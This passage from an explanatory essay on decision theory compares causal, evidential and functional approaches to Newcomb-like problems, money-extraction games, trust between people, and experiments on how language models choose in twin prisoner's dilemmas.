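| 6 | 3/7 | "zero" | 1.29 | −6 |

The chance of losing all six rounds was 1 in 140 by the agent's own estimates. A better statistician would notice that the forecasts alternate, and so would expect "one" next and say "zero". But Omega would have foreseen that too, and the agent would lose again.

Armstrong says that the agent can never learn that Omega predicts it well, although it can believe that Omega predicts everyone else perfectly. It may be more accurate to say that the agent can't use what it learns. One commenter said that CDT has an accurate map of the world and then breaks it. The agent can notice that its number has matched the forecast every time, and can expect another match. But when it compares acts, it gives each forecast the same probability whichever number it says, so the correlation doesn't affect the comparison.

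### Buying a box that is probably empty

If the problem is how CDT compares acts, a correct description of the predictor shouldn't help. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows this with a game that needs no repetition. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both know her predictions are 75 percent accurate.

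Whichever box the buyer picks, the chance that it contains money is only 25 percent, so buying yields on average

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Under EDT and FDT, the buyer keeps his dollar. Under CDT, he assigns probabilities to what the seller predicted, with *p*₁ for box 1, *p*₂ for box 2 and *p*₀ for neither. Each box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so box 1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and that box seems to be worth at least $1.50. He pays $1 for it, expecting a profit of at least 50 cents. Once he has paid, he can infer from his choice what the seller probably predicted, and he agrees with her that the box is worth 75 cents.

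The seller can still profit if her predictions are only 55 percent accurate, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT buyer then values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box it buys pays 94.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer is even easier to predict if the seller can read its source code.

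The buyer could make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin, but under CDT a toss is never strictly better than choosing the better box. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically therefore also follows the theory. Adding a cent to one box may remove the tie. A seller who can watch the buyer may empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a buyer who follows CDT would not do it.

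So far the buyer loses money only on average, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it, as any outside observer would. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An EDT agent who knew on Monday that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the fault lies in the CDT reasoning on Tuesday.

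Causal decision theorists already accept that their advice on Newcomb's problem changes once Omega has made its forecast. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, so the buyer changes his mind only because causal decision theory treats a present choice differently from a future one.

He could follow on Tuesday the plan CDT would have favoured on Monday. He would then turn down the 20-cent offer, because buying no box is better than paying 20 cents and getting nothing. But he would still buy a box in the one-step game. This repair also makes advice depend on trivial details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have wanted before her first decision, she takes one box only because the peppermint decision came before the scan.

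Monday's reasoning also complicates Armstrong's game. An agent that has learned how accurate Omega is will expect to lose future rounds, even while it expects to win this one. If it thinks it has an even chance of winning this round, it should leave when it expects more than two losses in later rounds. If it expects to leave next time anyway, playing once more looks worthwhile. Armstrong's calculation is therefore safest for an agent that considers one round at a time, though an agent that always planned to quit after the next round would also play forever.

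### Beliefs that change during deliberation

A commenter on *Predictors exist* objected that a sensible CDT agent would keep revising its estimate of the forecast as it deliberated. Like the man who meets Death in Damascus, it should treat leaning toward an option as evidence that the predictor had forecast that option, and then lean the other way. The commenter thought the agent would find no stable estimate and decline to play. In this view, Armstrong had blamed a decision theory for a mistake in the agent's model of the world.

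Philosophers have developed a version of CDT along these lines, called deliberational CDT. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that critics misapply CDT when they make an agent choose before it has processed all its information about what its acts would cause. Under his principle of Full Information, an agent should act only on beliefs that incorporate all such evidence freely available to it, which can include its own leanings. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, likewise describes deliberation in which the agent's only new information is how its deliberation has gone so far. After reading about this approach, the commenter accepted that Armstrong's example works against conventional CDT but not against the deliberational version.

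The concession may not be enough. In Armstrong's game, an agent that revises its beliefs in this way ends up thinking that "zero" and "one" are equally likely to be the forecast. It then expects to gain 1 by saying either number and 0 by leaving, so it has no causal reason to leave. If chance breaks the tie in a way that Omega can't foresee, the agent wins half the time and was right to play. But if a predictable feature of its program breaks the tie, it loses as before.

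Leaving isn't stable either, because an agent that was sure it would leave would conclude that Omega had forecast this and that neither number would match. Similarly, in Oesterheld and Conitzer's game, a buyer who expects to buy nothing should think both boxes are full, and one who expects to buy box 1 should prefer box 2. None of the three options is ratifiable, meaning that none still looks best to someone who expects to take it.

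With an unpredictable coin, choosing each box half the time is ratifiable and earns 50 cents on average. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin, again no option is ratifiable. Schwarz makes a similar point about Death in Damascus. Suppose Death is right only 60 percent of the time, but his sister kills anyone who ends up unsure where to go. Simply picking either city seems better than deliberating until one is unsure, though neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz wants decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions should cover cases like these.

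Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* combines deliberation with risk aversion. This could help an agent that has reached even odds, since a cautious agent might refuse an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. But as the agent becomes confident that it will refuse, it should also become confident that Omega has foreseen this, and playing looks safe again.

Another worry is that deliberational CDT isn't purely causal. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that Joyce's version becomes FDT if one adds an intermediate step that should have no causal consequences. If so, the theory's recommendations depend on details that should be irrelevant to a causal theory.

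### An agent that draws its own arrows

Armstrong's own repair in *ACDT*, short for "(a)causal decision theory", keeps most of CDT's method. Like a CDT agent, an ACDT agent cuts the arrows that lead into its decision, but it then considers adding arrows from its decision to any other node on the graph, including a forecast made earlier. It works out which graph best fits its experience and chooses the act with the best consequences in that graph. Armstrong takes no position on whether the extra arrows represent influence on the past or just the presence of a good predictor. He grants that adding them may seem gratuitous, but thinks that cutting the incoming arrows was too.

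Suppose the agent starts Armstrong's game with 1 percent credence in a graph with an arrow, where the forecast matches the agent's number 99 percent of the time, and 99 percent credence in a graph without it, where the forecast is as good as a coin toss. Each loss is 1.98 times as likely with the arrow as without it. Playing is worth −0.96 with the arrow and 1 without it, so the agent should leave once its credence in the arrow passes 51 percent. That takes seven losses, or 21 if the agent's initial credence in the arrow is one in a million.

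Armstrong assumes that the agent in Newcomb's problem has tried both one-boxing and two-boxing a few times. The agent needs to try both because if it always took both boxes, it would always find the opaque one empty, whether the forecast responds to its choice or the predictor never fills the box. An agent that begins by trusting the ordinary causal graph may therefore never collect the evidence against it.

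With enough varied experience, ACDT gives most of the answers that timeless decision theory (TDT), FDT and updateless decision theory (UDT) were built to give.

| Problem | ACDT, after enough experience | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Same as TDT, FDT and UDT |
| Armstrong's number game | Leaves | Same as FDT |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy | Cooperates | Same as TDT and FDT |
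| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pays the driver | Same as FDT |
| Termite letter | Refuses to pay | Same as FDT |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses to pay | UDT pays |

The termite letter is the hardest of these to learn. An agent that recorded only the letters it received would find that it never had termites when it paid and always had them when it refused, and might conclude that paying keeps termites away. To correct this, it also has to count the times when no letter came, so it can see that its decision affects whether it gets a letter but not whether it has termites. Armstrong considered allowing new arrows only to the nodes that had pointed into the decision, which would have prevented the mistake. He rejected this because one of those nodes is the agent's decision algorithm, a logical object that might not exist physically, and he wanted ACDT to be able to learn other kinds of connection.

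In the counterfactual mugging, ACDT has no suitable place to draw the arrow. The agent makes a decision only if the coin lands tails, but it can win the prize only if the coin lands heads. If the game happened often, the agent might notice that those who pay on tails get rewarded on heads, but Armstrong thought this too much of a hack. He preferred to draw the arrows from the agent's policy or its code, so that an ACDT agent would choose a policy, as a UDT agent does.

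One-shot problems are a more general difficulty. A traveller who has to learn from experience that drivers abandon people who won't pay may die the first time it happens. Watching others would help, but ACDT would also have to learn that similar agents in similar situations get similar results. Trade between agents who can never interact is harder still, since neither side sees whether the other delivered. Armstrong compares it to a Newcomb problem in which the money goes to a charity that may not exist and the chooser never finds out.

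He suggests giving the agent better prior beliefs, so that evidence that would convince a person that a predictor is accurate also convinces the agent. The priors could also include facts about when two algorithms give the same output. This would make ACDT quicker and bring it close to UDT, but whoever wrote the priors would have to know when a forecast depends on the agent's algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares left that problem open for FDT. In a single game against an unfamiliar predictor, the agent's choice depends almost entirely on its priors.

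### Infra-Bayesian agents

Another repair is to let the agent use several probability distributions over the forecasts instead of one. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a CDT buyer could consider a set of distributions including one where box 1 is probably empty and another where box 2 is. If he judges each option by its worst case, he buys neither box. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more under every distribution.

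Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, uses the same worst-case rule but can let the set of distributions depend on the agent's policy. It separates uncertainty that an agent can express in probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds for choosing probabilities. After an observation, the agent still includes the value of the possibilities it has ruled out, as a constant, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent would drop them. Similarly, UDT still counts the heads outcome after the coin lands tails.

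Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind and tested it in May 2026 on a small Newcomb problem. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a policy, which is a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and fills the opaque box with probability

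*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

At α = 1 the predictor fills the box exactly as often as the agent one-boxes, and at α = 0.5 it guesses at random. These rules give the following averages.

| Accuracy α | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy, taking both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above.

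This result is much weaker than it sounds. The programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Because the environment was fully known, the worst-case rule had only one case to consider and reduced to ordinary expected value. The paper claims better results than "classical decision theory agents", but no CDT or EDT agent was run on the problem. The paper argues that CDT would take both boxes. It accepts that EDT would take one, but argues that it would do so for the wrong reason. The simulation confirms that an agent told how its policy affects the box can pick the best policy.

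The comparison with other learning agents came from a separate test with no predictor. Each agent repeatedly chose between two arms that paid 1 unit with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better arm could also lose 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated this as Knightian uncertainty. Regret is how much less an agent earns than an agent with full knowledge would expect to earn.

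| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm that looked best. Caution protected the infra-Bayesian agent from a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times that of a well-informed Bayesian. Armstrong's game would involve a similar trade-off. An agent that assumed the worst about both numbers would leave at once. That is the right choice against Omega, but against an opponent who was only guessing, the agent would miss an average gain of 2 from playing until it won.

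Whether an ordinary learning agent would discover one-boxing depends on what the predictor reads. Suppose a perfect predictor reads only the policy, as in the 2026 experiment, and the agent one-boxes half the time. The opaque box is then full half the time whichever act the agent takes, so one-boxing averages $5 and two-boxing averages $6. An agent that learns the average reward of each act will drift towards two-boxing, and the box will be full less and less often, until the agent gets only $1 a game. ACDT would also miss the connection unless it compared periods when its policy was different or drew the causal arrow from its policy. Bell and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021. As Aryal and colleagues report it, agents that learn the values of acts can settle only on ratifiable policies in such environments, and may never reach the best one.

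Training on similar games may also shift a language model's answers about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training the model Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning in environments resembling a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. On 130 questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The questions measured the model's stated views, which may differ from how it would choose against a predictor.

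## Newcomb-like choices outside the thought experiment

Omega is hypothetical, but people constantly decide how to treat each other by guessing what the other person will do. A landlord guesses whether a tenant will pay, and a manager guesses whether a new employee will work hard. Some LessWrong writers concluded from such cases that Newcomb's problem is part of ordinary life. Whether they are right depends on how accurate these guesses are and what they are based on.

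### A proposal of marriage

Andrew Critch's 2010 LessWrong post *Newcomb's problem happened to me*, published under the name Academian, tells the story of a friend, Joe, who wanted to marry a woman called Kate. She would accept only a man who was certain he would never try to leave her. Joe put the chance of a happy marriage at 90 percent. He valued a happy marriage at 125 and an unhappy one at −125, so marriage was worth 100 to him on average.

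If Joe proposed sincerely, Kate would believe him and there was an 80 percent chance that she would say yes, so a sincere proposal was worth 80. If he proposed insincerely, she would believe him only half the time, so the proposal was worth 40. But Joe followed causal decision theory (CDT) and believed that he would try to leave if the marriage made him unhappy, so he couldn't honestly tell Kate that he never would.

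In Critch's comparison, marriage corresponds to the $1,000,000 and the option of leaving to the $1,000. The option is worth 12.5, since it spares Joe a loss of 125 in one case out of ten. Critch values an insincere proposal at 40 without counting this option, and including it raises the value only to 45 (0.5 × 0.8 × 112.5). Kate only has to see through more than one insincere proposal in nine for sincerity to be the better policy.

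In Critch's account, Joe noticed the resemblance to Newcomb's problem, made a moral commitment never to leave Kate, and proposed sincerely. Several readers thought this ending showed that Joe had faced a different problem. A causal decision theorist would also commit himself if he could, because the commitment causes Kate to believe him, whereas Newcomb's chooser learns of the game only after the prediction. One reader replied that the comparison should start later, when Joe is married and unhappy. Staying would then be like turning down the $1,000 when the million is already visible, and under causal decision theory he should leave. Another thought it would make no sense for Joe to stay just because Kate would otherwise have refused him.

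In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz found that his students reasoned much as Joe did. The one-boxers argued that committing to one box makes the million likely, and few of them followed evidential decision theory (EDT). Many agreed that their argument also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. Schwarz finds the argument most convincing when the chooser knows in advance that she will face the game. People in everyday examples often have this knowledge, which may be why the examples look like Newcomb's problem to anyone who one-boxes for the students' reason. But knowing in advance also lets a causal decision theorist commit in time.

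The story also requires Kate to foresee what Joe will do decades later, which is difficult. One reader put the chance of divorce at about 95 percent if Joe became unhappy, whatever he had vowed. If that is roughly right, Kate can tell whether Joe means his vow today but not whether he will keep it, so whether she marries him depends on his sincerity and has little to do with his later choice.

### Loyalty to someone who has trusted you

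About six years later, Critch applied the idea to trust in general. Suppose someone looks you in the eye and gives you a great opportunity, hoping that you won't exploit it. Before making the offer, they had some chance of predicting how you would treat it. Critch therefore sees this as a transparent Newcomb problem, with the opportunity as the visible million and the gain from betrayal as the extra $1,000. He concludes that you should be loyal even if betrayal wouldn't hurt your reputation and you no longer like the person. The reason for loyalty is stronger if the opportunity was worth more or the person understood you better.

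Critch thinks it is a mistake to reply that the benefit is already yours, so giving something up for it now would be like honouring a sunk cost. In his view, this reply, like two-boxing, assumes you know that you are not the version of yourself the other person imagined before deciding to trust you.

His weak predictor, which is perfect only 10 percent of the time, is meant to show that the other person can be a poor judge. One-boxing remains the better policy as long as the predictor is perfect more than one time in 1,000.

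That threshold depends on a prize 1,000 times as large as the temptation, and people who betray someone's trust rarely gain as little as a thousandth of what that trust was worth. Suppose Ruth, a carpenter about to move abroad, considers passing her customers on to Maya in return for $6,000 at the end of the year. They sign nothing, and Ruth will have no way to collect. The customers are worth $30,000 to Maya, so if Ruth passes them on, Maya will gain $24,000 if she pays and $30,000 if she doesn't.

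| Chance of an offer to someone who would pay | Chance of an offer to someone who wouldn't | Average gain from paying | Average gain from not paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | $19,200 | $12,000 |
| 60% | 48% | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| 60% | 55% | $14,400 | $16,500 |

Paying is the better policy only if Ruth is more than 1.25 times as likely to make the offer to someone who would pay than to someone who wouldn't. In the second row, the two probabilities must differ by more than 12 percentage points, whereas in Newcomb's problem a difference of 0.1 points is enough. If Ruth had asked for $15,000, she would have to be more than twice as likely to make the offer to someone who would pay.

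Once Ruth has made the offer, CDT and EDT both recommend that Maya keep the $6,000, just as they recommend that she take both boxes when she can see the million. Only a theory that evaluates policies, such as updateless decision theory, can recommend paying for the sake of an offer she already has. Even such a theory can recommend it only if Ruth's judgement depends on Maya's decision, not if the two merely correlate.

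### What other people can read

Nate Soares holds that most choices involving other people are Newcomb-like, because people constantly give away information about how they make decisions, and others act on it. People form first impressions almost instantly, read expressions that others can't fully control, and get to know someone before hiring or living with them. When Soares worked at Google and needed several team leads to approve a project, he pitched it to each one differently, based on what he thought would persuade them.

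Soares illustrates the point with a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether she then answers boldly or timidly. A candidate who comes across as shy gets nothing if she is timid and loses the equivalent of $10 if she is bold, because the interviewers laugh at her. Once the first impression is settled, then, being timid never does worse than being bold. But in the example, a candidate who knows that she will be timid comes across as shy and doesn't get the job, while one who knows that she will be bold comes across as confident and gets it.

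One reader questioned the last step, suggesting that people may seem shy because they hate being laughed at, not because of what they have decided to do in the interview. A candidate with that trait would look shy whatever she decided, and boldness would cost her $10. The case would then resemble the smoking lesion, with the fear of ridicule in place of the lesion. Soares accepted a similar correction from another reader and added the condition that someone who was going to act differently must also have given different signals.

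A correlation between choices and payoffs doesn't by itself make a choice Newcomb-like. One reader imagined Mr. Psi, an eccentric billionaire who interviews each player for hours before offering a transparent box with $1 and an opaque box with either $1,000 or nothing. Players who took only the opaque box have averaged $216, and those who took both have averaged $113. But according to his records, he considers only the player's religion, filling the opaque box for theists and leaving it empty for atheists. A player who knows this and knows her own beliefs gains nothing by taking only the opaque box.

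Ruth may be partly like Mr. Psi. Suppose she makes the offer to 80 percent of people who would pay and 40 percent of those who wouldn't, but judges them mostly by age and family background. If Maya became someone who wouldn't pay and her background stayed the same, her chance of an offer might fall only from 80 to 70 percent. Paying would then be worth $19,200 and not paying $21,000. The full 40-point gap would favour paying, but only 10 points of it depend on Maya's decision.

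Some signals do track a decision as a person makes it. Skoltech's *Eyes Wide Open* (2017) reports an experiment with a mobile eye-tracker in which eye movements could indicate whether someone was about to betray or cooperate with a partner. But a signal like this can't help Ruth, who has to decide a year before Maya does. And if an observer responds to the signal, Maya's deliberation helps cause the response. CDT can account for that effect, so it too gives her a reason to settle on cooperating if she can't hide her intention.

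A choice is therefore most like Newcomb's problem when the other person decides first, using evidence of how the chooser will later reason. Choices by people with settled principles probably come closest, since Ruth may know how Maya thinks about promises and Maya may think the same way a year later. *against newcomb* (2025), a blog essay, denies that Newcomb's problem is relevant to real life. It argues that of three attempts to make the problem realistic, the first misses its essence, the second leaves the chooser with no decision to make, and the third could never happen. The essay may be right about exact copies of the problem, but Ruth's offer only requires that she judge Maya moderately well and that the promise come due later.

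### Reputation and habit

A causal decision theorist can have ordinary reasons to pay Ruth. If there is a 20 percent chance that Maya's customers will hear about the broken promise, and this would cost her $40,000 in later business, cheating has an expected cost of $8,000 and saves only $6,000. Or she might feel so guilty that saving $6,000 isn't worth it. In either case she should pay according to CDT, so paying would not show which theory she follows.

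Soares accepts much of this. He thinks people usually handle Newcomb-like situations well because they care about honour, fairness and reputation. These concerns may have developed for repeated dealings in small groups, and they still work when people meet only once. This helps explain why CDT, which fails against Omega, causes so little trouble in daily life. It also makes it hard to find an everyday case where functional decision theory gives better advice than CDT gives to someone who already cares about these things.

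### How well strangers predict each other

Experiments give some idea of how much people can tell about one another. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students talked for ten minutes in groups of three, then played a Prisoner's Dilemma they hadn't been told about beforehand. For each of the other two group members, a student could either keep $3 or give it to that person, in which case the experimenters doubled it.

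Cooperating cost $3, and a partner's cooperation was worth $6. EDT therefore recommended cooperating only if this raised the probability that the partner cooperated by more than 50 percentage points. The students guessed each other's choices no better than chance, so reading each other could not have made them cooperate anywhere near that much more often with cooperators than with defectors. They still cooperated in 66 percent of their choices.

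The students cooperated more if they had grown up in a wealthier area, and more with partners whom others rated as attractive. These facts have little to do with how anyone reasons about the game, so someone who used them to forecast the students' choices would be closer to Neal's statistical predictor than to Omega.

People may predict each other's choices better when they know that a game is coming. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, pooled six studies in which players talked before a game they knew about and then predicted each other's choices. The predictions were better than chance overall, although the first of the paper's three new studies found no such ability. Sparks and colleagues consider announced games the more important test, because defectors then have a reason to hide their plans. But Manson and colleagues point out that players who know about the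 game may also be able to make promises, and predicting their choices then depends partly on spotting lies.

Better-than-chance accuracy can still fall far short of a 50-point gap. Most of the cooperation in these games probably has other causes, such as kindness or concern for reputation. Sparks and colleagues doubt that players who have just talked for several minutes with students from their own university treat even an anonymous game as truly isolated. They note that in other experiments, pictures of eyes alone have made people more cooperative.

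### Language models

Dependence is doubtful between Ruth and Maya, but it is easier to find between AI systems. Two agents may run the same language model and so use the same process to decide. They may still not be exact copies, because their users may have given them different instructions or run the model in different software.

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, which tests whether a model leans towards causal or evidential reasoning. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) says that Oesterheld's team found attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory in more capable models, and that Anthropic later reported the same pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

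Kundu and colleagues then had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. These are the students' payoffs divided by three. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similarly the other agent reasoned and reached conclusions. They sampled ten decisions from each model at each score.

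Many models treated the score as the probability, *s*, that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50 percent.

| Model | Choices as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switch sharply from defecting to cooperating |
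| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Switch more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also goes from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, and never at higher scores |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more at high scores |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. When told nothing about similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The models' written reasoning regularly cited their own payoff and rarely the total for both players, so concern for the other player doesn't seem to explain the change. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100 percent. Its written reasoning was that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that another player who thinks the same way will therefore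 defect too.

The models also responded sensibly when the payoffs changed. With mutual cooperation worth 10 points and lone defection worth 11, the break-even score falls to 10 percent, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower scores. The models were less sensitive to where the score came from. When the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified it as noise, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent.

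Scores from real comparisons raised a similar problem. Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers to 150 decision-theory questions from Oesterheld's dataset, then had the models play each other with that score in the prompt. The models averaged 1.43 points with these scores and 1.71 with scores from a personality test, even though the decision-theory questions are much more relevant to the game. The models seem to have responded more to the size of the score than to what it measured.

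A model's answers to questions about Newcomb's problem are therefore weak evidence of how it would act in a real one. A model might endorse EDT because it has read many arguments for it, and still choose differently when its choice has consequences for a user. Small changes to the prompt also greatly affected behavior in these games. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating above a score of 80 percent when the prompt didn't say where the score came from, but cooperated at high rates from 60 percent up when the prompt named a source. When the prompt described how different the two agents were instead of how similar, it always defected. Kundu and colleagues chose their models partly to limit costs and mostly ran them at a low reasoning setting, so stronger models may be more consistent.
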